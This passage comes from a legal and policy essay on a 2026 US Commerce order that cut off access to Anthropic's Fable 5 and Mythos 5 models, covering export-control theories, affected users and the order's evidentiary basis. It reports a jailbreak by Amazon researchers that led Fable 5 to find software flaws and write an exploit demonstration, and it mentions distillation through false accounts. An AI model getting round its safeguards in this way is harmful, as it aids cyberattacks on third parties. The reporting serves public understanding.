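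The comparison works better for the accountant in Chicago than for the programmer in Toronto, because the exclusion for object code applies only to deemed exports, and sending object code to Canada is an ordinary export of software. The 2014 opinion is a better reply for users abroad. The storefront customers in that opinion could also have studied how an application behaved and written an imitation, and BIS still found that no software had left the country.

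The 2016 rule also addresses who is responsible for a release. In BIS's example, an intruder breaks into a company's database, and the intruder, not the company, causes the release of the technology stored there. By the same logic, if distillation is a release at all, a laboratory that distills Fable 5 through false accounts would be responsible for it. BIS made an exception for a company that conspires with the intruder or knows what is about to happen, and "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. Anthropic's repeated public warnings that foreign laboratories harvest its answers could therefore hurt it, because they make it harder to claim that it didn't know.

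The risk of distillation is perhaps the government's best version of the argument, but it justifies a much narrower order. Distillation requires a large number of answers. Anthropic may know that certain accounts are collecting answers for this purpose, or that accounts with a certain pattern of traffic probably are, but it has no such knowledge about an accountant who asks forty questions a week about depreciation. An order based on this risk would limit query volume, require checks on heavy users, or cut off particular laboratories.

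### The answers

A hosted model's output is the only thing certain to reach the user. If the output contains controlled technology or source code, sending it to Toronto is an export, and showing it to a Canadian accountant in Chicago is a deemed export. The definition of release includes written exchanges, regardless of whether an engineer or a machine wrote the text.

The government's most promising theory, which Rozenshtein develops, is that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology. The EAR, as he quotes them, define technology as "information necessary" for the development or use of an item they cover, and those items include some equipment and software for carrying out cyberattacks. An answer that takes a foreign user through the design of such software could therefore qualify. This theory avoids the question of whether anything was released, because nobody disputes that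 the user received the answer.

Whether the governing word is "necessary" or "required", a model's answer qualifies only if its information matters to a particular item that the rules cover. Mayer Brown contrasts "necessary" in ECRA with "required" in the EAR, while Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both quote "necessary" from the EAR. A recipe, a tax calculation or a corrected spreadsheet formula does not qualify. Most answers about security probably would not either, since explaining why a password is weak does not help anyone develop a controlled product. A working attack program or detailed instructions for building one might qualify.

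The 2009 opinion gives Anthropic a possible reply even there. In it, BIS reasoned that when a user exports results from rented machines, the provider is not the exporter because the user benefits from the export. In 2014 it likewise described the foreign user as causing the processed data to come back. That reasoning fits a customer who uploads sales figures and gets a chart much better than one who enters a single sentence and gets forty pages of know-how. In the second case, a court could reasonably hold that the know-how came from Anthropic.

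The bigger difficulty, as the Harvard essay notes, is that Lutnick's order named the models but no individual outputs. Most of the answers it blocked did not exist yet when the letter arrived. The essay suggests that Commerce was therefore regulating potential access to future outputs, which conflicts with the same sentence of the 2016 rule as regulating the running model does. The EAR require a license before a company sends controlled technology, not before it operates a machine that might produce some.

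Rozenshtein sees one way to defend the wider ban, which is to treat it as a precaution. If Anthropic's filters don't reliably stop dangerous answers, nobody can tell in advance which query will produce an attack program, and blocking all foreign access may be the only sure way to prevent one. If the filters do work, there is no need to block the harmless answers too. The defense therefore depends on how good the safeguards were, which Anthropic and the government disputed. Mayer Brown allows for a narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS was concerned with the models' offensive abilities and was not claiming jurisdiction over AI models generally.

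Commerce could have limited its order to the model's answers by listing the kinds of controlled technology it was worried about and requiring a license before Anthropic gave them to foreign persons. Anthropic would have had to tighten its filters for everyone or block those subjects until it could check users' nationality, and most customers would have noticed very little. That order would have rested on the strongest legal theory available for hosted models, but it would have done nothing about distillation and little to reassure officials who had just heard that someone had got past the filters.

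### The exclusion for published software

The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic has a "plausible out" in section 734.7 of the EAR, which excludes published technology and software from the regulations. The essay describes this exclusion as covering widely disseminated software, and Fable 5 was widely used. The essay also connects the exclusion with the First Amendment's protection of access to information.

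This defense looks weak for the model itself. Under BIS's definition, software is published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example from a library, at an open conference or on a public website. Anthropic sold the use of Fable 5 but did not give customers a copy of the software, so they could not pass one on. Mythos 5 is even further from qualifying, because only selected organizations could use it.

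The exclusion still exposes a tension in the government's position. If using Fable 5 amounts to receiving it, then on June 9 Anthropic gave the model to every member of the public who signed up, which begins to look like publication. Commerce would reply that customers have accounts, agree to terms of service, and cannot redistribute the model. That is true, but they cannot redistribute it because they don't have a copy, which undercuts the premise that using the model amounts to receiving it.

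The exclusion matters much more for a model's answers. Much of what a model explains is already published in textbooks, manuals and papers, so it falls outside the EAR. The exclusion doesn't cover a newly discovered flaw in an operating system, because nobody has published it.

An answer also doesn't count as published just because a competitor's model would give the same one. Anthropic's point that other models on the market could find the same flaws fits what Hoefer calls the incremental-risk approach, which judges a model by whether it adds anything to what an adversary can already get. Under the alternative, a capability-based approach, a dangerous ability is enough to justify control no matter who else offers it. The argument for the capability-based approach is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. Its drawback is that almost every frontier model has some ability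 that an official could call sensitive. Section 734.7 follows neither approach, since its only test is whether the information is public.

### Emergency powers as a substitute

If export control law does not cover hosted access, the President might be able to restrict it under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which allows him to restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) uses IEEPA to run most economic sanctions. IEEPA suits this purpose better in one respect, because it covers transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, not just exports. OFAC's sanctions on Russia already extend to certain cloud-based services. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged the difference in 2009, when it told a cloud company that it might need an OFAC license to serve some places or people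 even though the Export Administration Regulations did not apply.

The Harvard essay nevertheless describes IEEPA as a weaker legal basis than the EAR for this order. One reason is the statute's protection for informational materials, known as the Berman Amendment, although section 4817 carries the same limit. An order under IEEPA also requires a declared emergency. The most likely existing one is Executive Order 13873, on foreign threats to American information technology. That order covers what Americans buy from abroad rather than what they sell, and it asks agencies to identify particular countries or persons as adversaries, a label that would fit Canada poorly. OFAC also has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter, Commerce's fastest tool.

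Commerce could instead argue that BIS can restrict a cloud service because the Treasury's OFAC can, but the two agencies work under different statutes. OFAC's authority over a "transaction" does not change what "release" means in the EAR. Congress has apparently accepted BIS's practice of treating deemed exports as exports, because it has legislated around that practice without objecting. It has not similarly approved the idea that an export includes every service a foreigner uses.

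### The 2025 control on weights

The code 4E091 came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also created the first US export restrictions on model weights.

According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule's restrictions applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, which BIS used as a rough measure of ability. Companies could not send these models' weights to arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia. In the rest of the world, only companies headquartered in the United States' closest allies could store the weights, and only in data centers that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public.

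The rule concerned the location of copies of the weights, and it did not require a license when a foreigner sent a question to a model on an American server. Its guidance for cloud companies had the same focus. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a provider at risk of aiding a violation should ask whether its customer intended to export the model, and apply for a license if one was needed. That question makes sense only if the export happens later, when the finished model leaves the country.

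Companies never had to comply with the rule. Most of its requirements were due to start on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier BIS began to rescind it, told its officials not to enforce it, and promised a formal notice in the Federal Register, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). On May 31, 2026, BIS was still issuing guidance about which chip controls still applied despite the pause in enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The formal rescission came only with the November 2026 chip rule.

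4E091 was still in the regulations on June 12, 2026, although BIS had promised not to enforce it. Some accounts of the June order wrongly say the rule had already been rescinded. Rozenshtein wrote that President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, and the Harvard essay puts the rescission in May 2025. The entry does not support the letter, because Lutnick did not use it and it would not have covered customers anyway. But Commerce had a written definition of controlled weights available that evening and chose to name two products instead.

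### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would address the gap by amending ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, five months before the letter. It was still pending on June 30, according to Mayer Brown.

Both Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as evidence against the government, since the House would have had little reason to grant a power that BIS already had. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to settle a doubt, and one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot change what Congress meant by "export" in 2018. The cloud opinions and the 2016 rule are better evidence because BIS was interpreting its own regulations in them.

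If the bill became law, it would give BIS authority over remote access to an item, but BIS would still need to decide what kind of item a model is and which foreign users need a license.

### The November 2026 rule on chips

Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had found they could rent them in data centers in countries where the chips were legal. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule that took effect on November 19 was meant to close that route. The technology in question is chips and servers, despite the document's title.

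The new section 744.24 requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into certain data centers. According to Morrison Foerster, these are data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip capacity, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centers that share work over a network can count as one. The requirement also applies if an owner who bought chips for another purpose later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

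The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had used a milder version of this approach in a January 2026 rule. Companies applying for certain chip licenses had to show that the buyer would screen out unauthorized remote users. They also had to list remote users located in, or owned by parties in, eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

Both rules control chips, and they apply when a chip is moved or its use changes. The remote customer matters because of what the chip will be used for. BIS did not declare that renting out a computer exports it. If it believed that remote access was already an export, it could have required a license for the rental itself, without writing provisions about what sellers know and how to add up linked data centers. This indirect design suggests that BIS still doubts it can regulate access directly.

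An American developer that runs its model on servers in Virginia therefore seems to be outside section 744.24, wherever its customers are, because the chips never leave the United States. If a developer runs its model in Malaysia and Chinese-owned companies use it heavily enough, the data center might be providing "significant" computing power for them, and whoever supplies or operates the chips might need a license. People commenting on the rule could usefully ask whether selling answers counts as providing computing power. Even if it does, the license would be for the chips and would not involve a customer in Toronto.

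The rule does not show that BIS has abandoned the theory behind the June letter. BIS was writing about hardware and had no need to mention models. It also made several claims about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements that Morrison Foerster calls significant but contestable, so it is not retreating on every issue. Because BIS deleted 4E091 without a replacement, the control list has no entry written for model weights. To restrict a particular model now, Commerce would have to write a new rule or send another letter.

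## Who lost access and who kept it

Lutnick's letter took effect on the evening of June 12, and by the next morning no customer anywhere could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The letter required a license for those two models only for foreign persons and foreign destinations, so Americans in the United States were still allowed to use them. They lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. The models the letter did not name, including Mythos Preview, stayed online.

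The table covers six kinds of user from June 12 until June 26, when Lutnick made his first exceptions. Each cell gives the effect of the letter, then what happened in practice. "Barred" means Anthropic needed a license to provide the model.

| User | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen, in the US | Not barred; off | Not barred; off, and only partners had it before | Not named; on, but only at partners | Not named; on |
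| Green-card holder, in the US | Not barred; off | Not barred; off, and only partners had it before | Not named; on, but only at partners | Not named; on |
| Anthropic engineer on a work visa | Barred; off | Barred; off | Not named; no reported change | Not named; on |
| US Glasswing partner with foreign staff | Foreign staff barred; off for all staff | Foreign staff barred; off for all staff | Not named; on at Cisco and Dragos | Not named; on |
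| Foreign Glasswing partner | Barred; off | Barred; off | Not named; probably on, but unconfirmed | Not named; on |
| Consumer abroad | Barred; off | Barred; never had it | Not named; never had it | Not named; on |

The letter barred the visa-holding engineer from the public Fable 5 but not from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public.

### Green-card holders and foreign staff

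Some reports described the barred group too broadly. Fortune (2026) wrote that the directive covered Anthropic's "own non-citizen employees". WIRED's story, carried in AI News' *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* (2026), said it covered "immigrants inside the US". Green-card holders are both non-citizens and immigrants, so a reader of either report would wrongly conclude that they had lost legal access.

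A rumor then spread online that the order had locked out Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had joined Anthropic the month before. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* corrects the rumor by noting that Karpathy has a green card, though its full headline still describes him as locked out "Because He's Not American".

The directive did not cover lawful permanent residents, because section 772.1 of the EAR excludes them, along with citizens and protected persons, from its definition of "foreign person." Lutnick put that term in quotation marks, which points to the EAR definition. As printed in the Federal Register (2016), the definition also treats "foreign national" as a synonym, so Anthropic did not describe a larger group when it used that phrase in its statement. The phrase probably caused much of the confusion, because in ordinary speech a Slovak with a green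 card is still a foreign national. Congress put the same exclusion into ECRA, as the US Code's *Definitions* (2019) shows, and BIS also tells employers about it in its guidance on deemed exports.

The Harvard Law Review essay describes foreign persons as people who are neither citizens nor "lawful residents", leaving out the word "permanent". An engineer on a work visa lives in the United States lawfully but is still a foreign person.

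Green-card holders kept access only while they were in the United States. The letter also covered "any destination worldwide", so a green-card holder on a business trip to Seoul lost access, just as an American citizen in Lisbon did.

Foreign ownership does not make an organization a foreign person. For example, a Korean manufacturer's Delaware subsidiary is not a foreign person, although a Korean engineer working there on a visa is. An American bank in Project Glasswing could therefore receive Mythos 5 without a license, as long as its security team included no foreign persons. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists these foreign employees of US companies and cyber defenders at international partners among the people the ban affected.

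When BIS licenses the release of technology to a company, the license normally also covers the company's permanent and regular foreign employees at the licensed site. This did not help the American bank's foreign employees, because the bank needed no license for itself and so had none that could cover them. Lutnick resolved this on June 26 by expressly exempting the foreign employees of the organizations on the approved list.

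### Why Americans lost access too

Under the 2016 rule, sending technology or software to someone in the United States who is not a foreign person is not an export. Lutnick's license requirement therefore did not apply to a US citizen in Denver, for example, and he did not order Anthropic to cut off such users.

Anthropic switched off both models because it could not check customers' nationality in the time it had. A company like Anthropic typically knows a customer's email address, payment card and internet address, which indicate roughly where a person is but reveal very little about citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off most customers abroad but left a Canadian accountant in Chicago online, and each of that accountant's queries might have been a violation. The only safe course was to switch off both models. Mayer Brown likewise reports Anthropic's position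 that blocking only foreign persons was not technically feasible "on short notice".

Short notice explains why access was cut off on June 12 better than it explains why it was still off on June 22. WIRED gives a second reason, that sorting users by nationality would be difficult while preserving their privacy. That is a serious objection for Fable 5, since Anthropic would have had to ask an enormous number of people for proof of citizenship or residence. It is less convincing for Mythos 5, which went to a limited number of organizations that Anthropic already knew. An American partner could in principle have limited the model to staff it knew to be citizens or permanent residents. It is unclear why Anthropic did not restore Mythos 5 on that basis within a few days. One plausible reason is that it was in daily talks with officials and had little to gain from testing the limits of the order.

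The shutdown was also close to what the administration had wanted. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. A rule that applied only to foreigners was an odd way to lock the model down, because it would have left the model available to every American, including any whose login a spy could steal. But because Anthropic could not apply the rule selectively, the government got the pause it had asked for. Nobody has shown that Lutnick wrote the letter with this outcome in mind.

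The number of people affected is uncertain. Anthropic's statement referred to the hundreds of millions of people who could have used Fable 5, which IBTimes UK reported as "hundreds of millions of paying customers". The model had been public for three days, and probably considerably fewer people had tried it.

Most people who had tried Fable 5 could fall back on another model. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models remained available, according to a legal note on Mondaq, and Opus 4.8 was already answering the requests that Fable 5's classifiers flagged. A consumer in Lisbon, for example, could still use Claude without the upgrade. The loss was greater for businesses that had already built Fable 5 into their work. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued the government.

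Less is known about access within Anthropic. The company announced that it was removing access for "all users", but the letter did not bar citizens and green-card holders on its staff from using the models internally. Some presumably did, because Anthropic's technical staff were meeting Commerce officials by June 15, and discussing a flaw in a model's safeguards would be hard without being able to run the model.

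### Why Mythos Preview stayed on

Mythos Preview remained available because Lutnick's letter did not name it. According to Techzine, the Glasswing members using it were at first unsure which models the order covered, since the government had not mentioned Mythos Preview and Anthropic had mostly referred to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They could not read the letter for the first few days, and even then a cautious reader could take its short form, "Mythos or Fable models", to cover anything called Mythos.

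Bloomberg reported on June 19 that Glasswing members could still use Mythos Preview. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, and Dragos, which protects industrial systems such as power plants, both confirmed that they had kept access. The figure of about 200 organizations cited in coverage is the size of the whole program, and Techzine, summarizing Bloomberg, writes only that "a number of" them still had access.

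These organizations were doing defensive security work, but neither that work nor their trustworthiness explains why they kept Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was also restricted to trusted partners, as Chow (2026) noted in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, and these organizations lost access to it. A security team that had moved its work to Mythos 5 on June 10, perhaps because it was cheaper, would have had to move back to Mythos Preview on June 13. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* leans toward trustworthiness as the explanation, calling it "telling" that the organizations with access were the ones doing defensive security work.

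Commerce does not seem to have objected to Anthropic's narrow reading of the letter. Lutnick's second letter, as quoted by Axios, refers to "Covered Models" and lifts the requirement only for "the Claude Mythos 5 Model". If he had thought Mythos Preview was also covered, he would have lifted the control on the newer and probably stronger model for his approved list and left it on the older one. It is much more likely that he never thought Mythos Preview was covered.

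### SK Telecom

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, had already lost access to Mythos Preview before the order. It joined the Glasswing program in the June 2 expansion and was out within days. According to WIRED's sources, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access because of alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied immediately. Nobody had threatened export controls at that point.

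The Washington Post reported the episode first, without naming the company, which left three Korean carriers under suspicion. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* describes how the White House reportedly came across the partner while checking the list of new members, and records the carriers' denials. LG Uplus, which uses equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, said it had never applied for Mythos. KT said it had reviewed the matter internally and found no such issues. SK Telecom also told a Korean newspaper that it had no ties to China, but WIRED later named it as the company.

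The public evidence against SK Telecom itself is thin. According to Tom's Hardware, it earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. The concern is about its parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* adds that the group held a stake in China Unicom, a state-owned carrier, until 2009, but a stake sold that long ago is weak evidence of a security risk in 2026. The group's current business in China is a better reason for concern, though the same reasoning would exclude a large share of the world's big manufacturers. Officials may also have had intelligence they did not share with reporters.

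SK Telecom had also been an investor in Anthropic since at least 2023, when it put in $100 million. An outsider might reasonably wonder whether Anthropic had vetted it as closely as it would have vetted a company that hadn't invested. But Anthropic had said the June expansion followed weeks of close collaboration with the US government, so the government had some chance to object earlier.

Accounts differ on how far this episode contributed to the June 12 order. A person close to Anthropic told WIRED that the company regarded the episode as separate from the jailbreak report, and that the letter mentioned neither the Korean company nor China. The claim about China is hard to reconcile with Reuters' account, in which Lutnick cited a risk of diversion to China and Russia, among others. The letter may refer to those countries only through the regulation it cites. Lutnick does not name SK Telecom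 in either account.

### ENISA

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had only been promised access, though it is often counted among those who lost access. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* traces the offer to a meeting between Anthropic and the European Commission in San Francisco on May 29. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access. A source told Agence Europe that the two sides were still working out the terms. In June, around the time of the order, Anthropic told ENISA that access was no longer possible.

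Techzine infers from this that Anthropic was judging organizations one by one in light of the export restrictions. That may be right, but the restrictions alone do not explain the refusal. If the offer was for Mythos Preview, the only Mythos model that existed in May, the letter gave Anthropic no legal reason to withdraw it. If the offer had since changed to Mythos 5, Anthropic needed a license. The press reports refer only to "Mythos", so we can't tell which model was offered. Anthropic may also have been cautious. It had just removed one foreign partner at the White House's request, and adding a foreign government agency that same month would have been bold.

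ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not get access to Mythos 5 until September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts this delay with the agency's access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came within about a week of that model's release on September 3. ENISA's access did not include the newest version of Mythos, 5.1, according to a later Techzine report, and the British government's AI testing institute did not get that version either. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that European officials were already frustrated in June by how much they had come to depend on decisions in Washington.

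### Whether other foreign partners kept the Preview

Foreign partners probably kept their access, but none is on record as saying so. Bloomberg reported that the organizations that joined on June 2 were in 15 countries, and WIRED names Samsung Electronics and the Korea Internet and Security Agency as members alongside SK Telecom. The letter gave Anthropic no reason to cut them off. If the company had removed dozens of foreign power companies and hospitals that week, at least one would probably have complained to a reporter.

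However, the two companies that confirmed their access, Cisco and Dragos, are American. SK Telecom's removal became public only because officials talked about it, so another foreign partner could have lost access without the public knowing. ENISA's experience suggests that Anthropic was more careful with foreign organizations than the letter required.

Mythos Preview mattered for longer to the foreign partners that kept it than to American partners. Approved US organizations regained Mythos 5 first, and Techzine reports that it stayed limited to them even after Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. A foreign utility that wanted a model of this class without the cybersecurity blocks therefore still had only the older Mythos Preview.

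### Whether leaving the Preview on weakens the government's case

If foreign spies might get hold of Mythos 5, they might also get hold of Mythos Preview, which has similar abilities. Lutnick required a license before a Canadian could use Fable 5 even for a harmless task, but a foreign company could use Mythos Preview to search for holes in an operating system without one. On its face, this makes it hard to believe that the danger was as urgent as the letter implied.

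The natural reply is that the letter was about diversion, which depends on who has access as well as on what the model can do. Anyone with an email address and a payment card could sign up for Fable 5, including a front company for Russian military intelligence. To get Mythos Preview, the same company would have had to persuade Anthropic that it ran critical infrastructure or maintained important software, and then pass a security check. Monitoring 200 organizations is also much easier than monitoring millions of accounts.

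This is a good reply for Fable 5. The SK Telecom episode partly supports it, because when officials objected to one partner, they asked for its removal and got it immediately. But the episode also shows that the government did not fully trust Anthropic's vetting. Officials who thought a company with links to China had got through once had some reason to worry about the other partners on the list, who were being offered Mythos Preview.

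The reply does not work for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had offered it to the same vetted partners and the risk of diversion through them was about the same. If vetting made Mythos Preview safe enough to leave running, it should have made Mythos 5 safe enough to leave running at Cisco. If it did not, Lutnick should have named Mythos Preview as well. Two weeks later he came close to conceding the point, writing to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. By then the government had approved the list of partners, which is a real difference, but it had not approved the organizations that had been using Mythos Preview all along.

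The best defense of the distinction is probably practical. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview since April and were still finding and repairing flaws, so cutting them off would have done real damage. Few of them could have come to depend on Mythos 5 in three days. This fits the official's remark to Axios about buying time to harden the government's systems, since a government that wants this done should let defenders keep their tools. That is a sensible reason to spare Mythos Preview, but it concerns the harm a ban would do, while the letter was based on the risk of diversion. Commerce officials may also not have considered Mythos Preview that Friday, because the report that had alarmed them was about Fable 5.

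## The evidence behind the order and the return of access in stages

Lutnick's June 12 letter gave no facts to support the risk he cited, but several accounts agree on what had alarmed officials that week. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*), had tested the newly released Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

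### How the report reached the White House

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to the Mythos models because hackers could use them to attack banks. Jassy stressed to Bessent that day that he was worried about the hacking capabilities of all developers' frontier models, but Lutnick's order the next day covered only Anthropic's.

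Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes the warning sound less accidental. In its account, Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share the report, and at least five other companies called that evening and the next morning. Nobody has said publicly what the other companies reported.

Kessler later cited the government's own evaluation of the risks to Congress. Officials had about a day to complete that evaluation if it began with Amazon's report, but they may have started earlier. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

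The agency was probably worried at that stage about who had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations it wanted to add, many of them overseas, and the administration had approved it. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, reportedly including SK Telecom. The White House told Axios that it first threatened export controls over that partner. A source close to Anthropic said the company removed the partner without a threat. Either way, Amazon's report reached officials who already doubted Anthropic's judgment.

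### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable 5's guardrails, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote, according to the Miami Herald. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

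Other officials were just as harsh. One blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another complained that Anthropic had released the model knowing it could be jailbroken (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). That complaint proves little, because Anthropic had said at launch that probably no model can resist every bypass, and officials left rival models with the same weakness on the market.

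Anthropic says a tester found a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without details. By this account, the 90-minute deadline came more than four hours before the letter, but Spencer Fane describes it as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter.

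Anthropic also says the government had let the launch go ahead. On June 13 a source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified officials several times and that they had not objected. Two days later its position was that it had received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5. That is a much stronger claim, and Axios cites no document for it.

The two sides agree that officials tried to get Fable 5 withdrawn, that Anthropic argued the finding was not serious, and that the models stayed up until after the letter arrived. So Anthropic declined to pull the model voluntarily, but the two sides dispute whether it also refused to fix the bypass. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was to do nothing, while the source close to the company said it never refused to resolve the issue.

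The 90-minute deadline also left Anthropic little choice between "fix it" and "pull it", since the company did not announce its fix until 18 days later. But Anthropic's complaint that officials gave it no details is weaker than it sounds, because Amazon had already told the company about the bypass.

Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained, and that the model had done the kind of work defenders need from it. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so her review was not quite independent.

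More than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals also objected to the order in a June 14 open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The letter is good evidence that people in the field thought export controls were the wrong tool. Most of the signatories had presumably not read Amazon's report, though, so the letter is little evidence of how serious this particular bypass was.

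### The comparison tests

Anthropic's main evidence is a set of tests on other models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could all identify the flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. It then tried the single exploit demonstration on eight models, and all of them reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

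If these results are right, they seriously weaken the case for the order as Lutnick framed it. He was worried about military intelligence services in China and Russia, but a Chinese model could already do everything Amazon had documented, so withdrawing Fable 5 would not have kept any of those capabilities from a Chinese agency.

But the tests cover only what Amazon's researchers asked for. Someone who had got past the safeguards could then have asked for something harder, and Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Officials needed to know how much of that ability the bypass would make available. Anthropic says the bypass "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". That may well be true, but a list of weaker models that pass the same test cannot establish it.

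Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large commercial stake in the result. It reported which models succeeded, but not how many attempts each one needed or how much guidance each received. A model can find a flaw much more easily if the tester points it to the right file. A model that succeeds once in fifty attempts is also less useful to an attacker than one that succeeds every time, though both "could" find the flaw.

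The exploit demonstration is another problem for Anthropic, which describes what the bypass allowed as routine defensive work that its safeguards block only out of caution. But in July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's safeguards are meant to stop, in which it classed exploit development as high-risk and wrote that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. In that one case, the bypass seems to have produced something Anthropic did intend to block. Anthropic can reply that a demonstration any small model can write is harmless, which is a fair point about the danger but doesn't show that the safeguards worked.

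The government has published no comparable evidence. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar Mythos had set. This suggests officials were judging the model by its full abilities, while Anthropic was judging the bypass by what it added to tools already on the market. The tests provide fairly good evidence about what the bypass added, but hardly any about whether the model's full abilities threatened national security.

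### June 26: exemption by name

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) calls this standard unattainable and warns that it may be incompatible with useful frontier models. In *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Wingrove and Metz (2026) report that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick in the following days while Amodei took a hands-off role.

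Lutnick addressed his second letter, dated June 26, to Brown. He left the worldwide license requirement in place and did not grant Anthropic a license, but he exempted certain recipients of Mythos 5 from the requirement: the organizations named in the letter's Annex A, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor, which broke the story, reported that the annex named more than 100 organizations, all American, including major companies and government agencies.

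Foreign staff at a bank on the list could now use Mythos 5 alongside their American colleagues without a license. The exemption made no legal difference to a Texas utility with an all-American security team, which had never needed one. But Anthropic restored access only to what it called "the approved set of providers", so the utility still had no access if it was not on the list. In practice, the list of exemptions from a rule about foreigners also determined which Americans could use the model.

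Lutnick granted no exemption for Fable 5. According to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026), he wrote that other requirements "remain in effect until further notice". As a result, an Anthropic engineer on a work visa could again use Mythos 5 without a license but not Fable 5, even though Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards.

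Starting with Mythos 5, the less protected model, still made some sense because its safety depends mainly on who has access, and Lutnick now had a list of names to rely on.

Lutnick reserved the right to change that list "at any time", Axios reported, and to adjust the license requirements for both models if circumstances changed. A hospital network that rebuilt its security work around Mythos 5 in July could therefore have lost the model for its foreign staff through another letter, just as everyone had lost access in June.

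### Who chose the names

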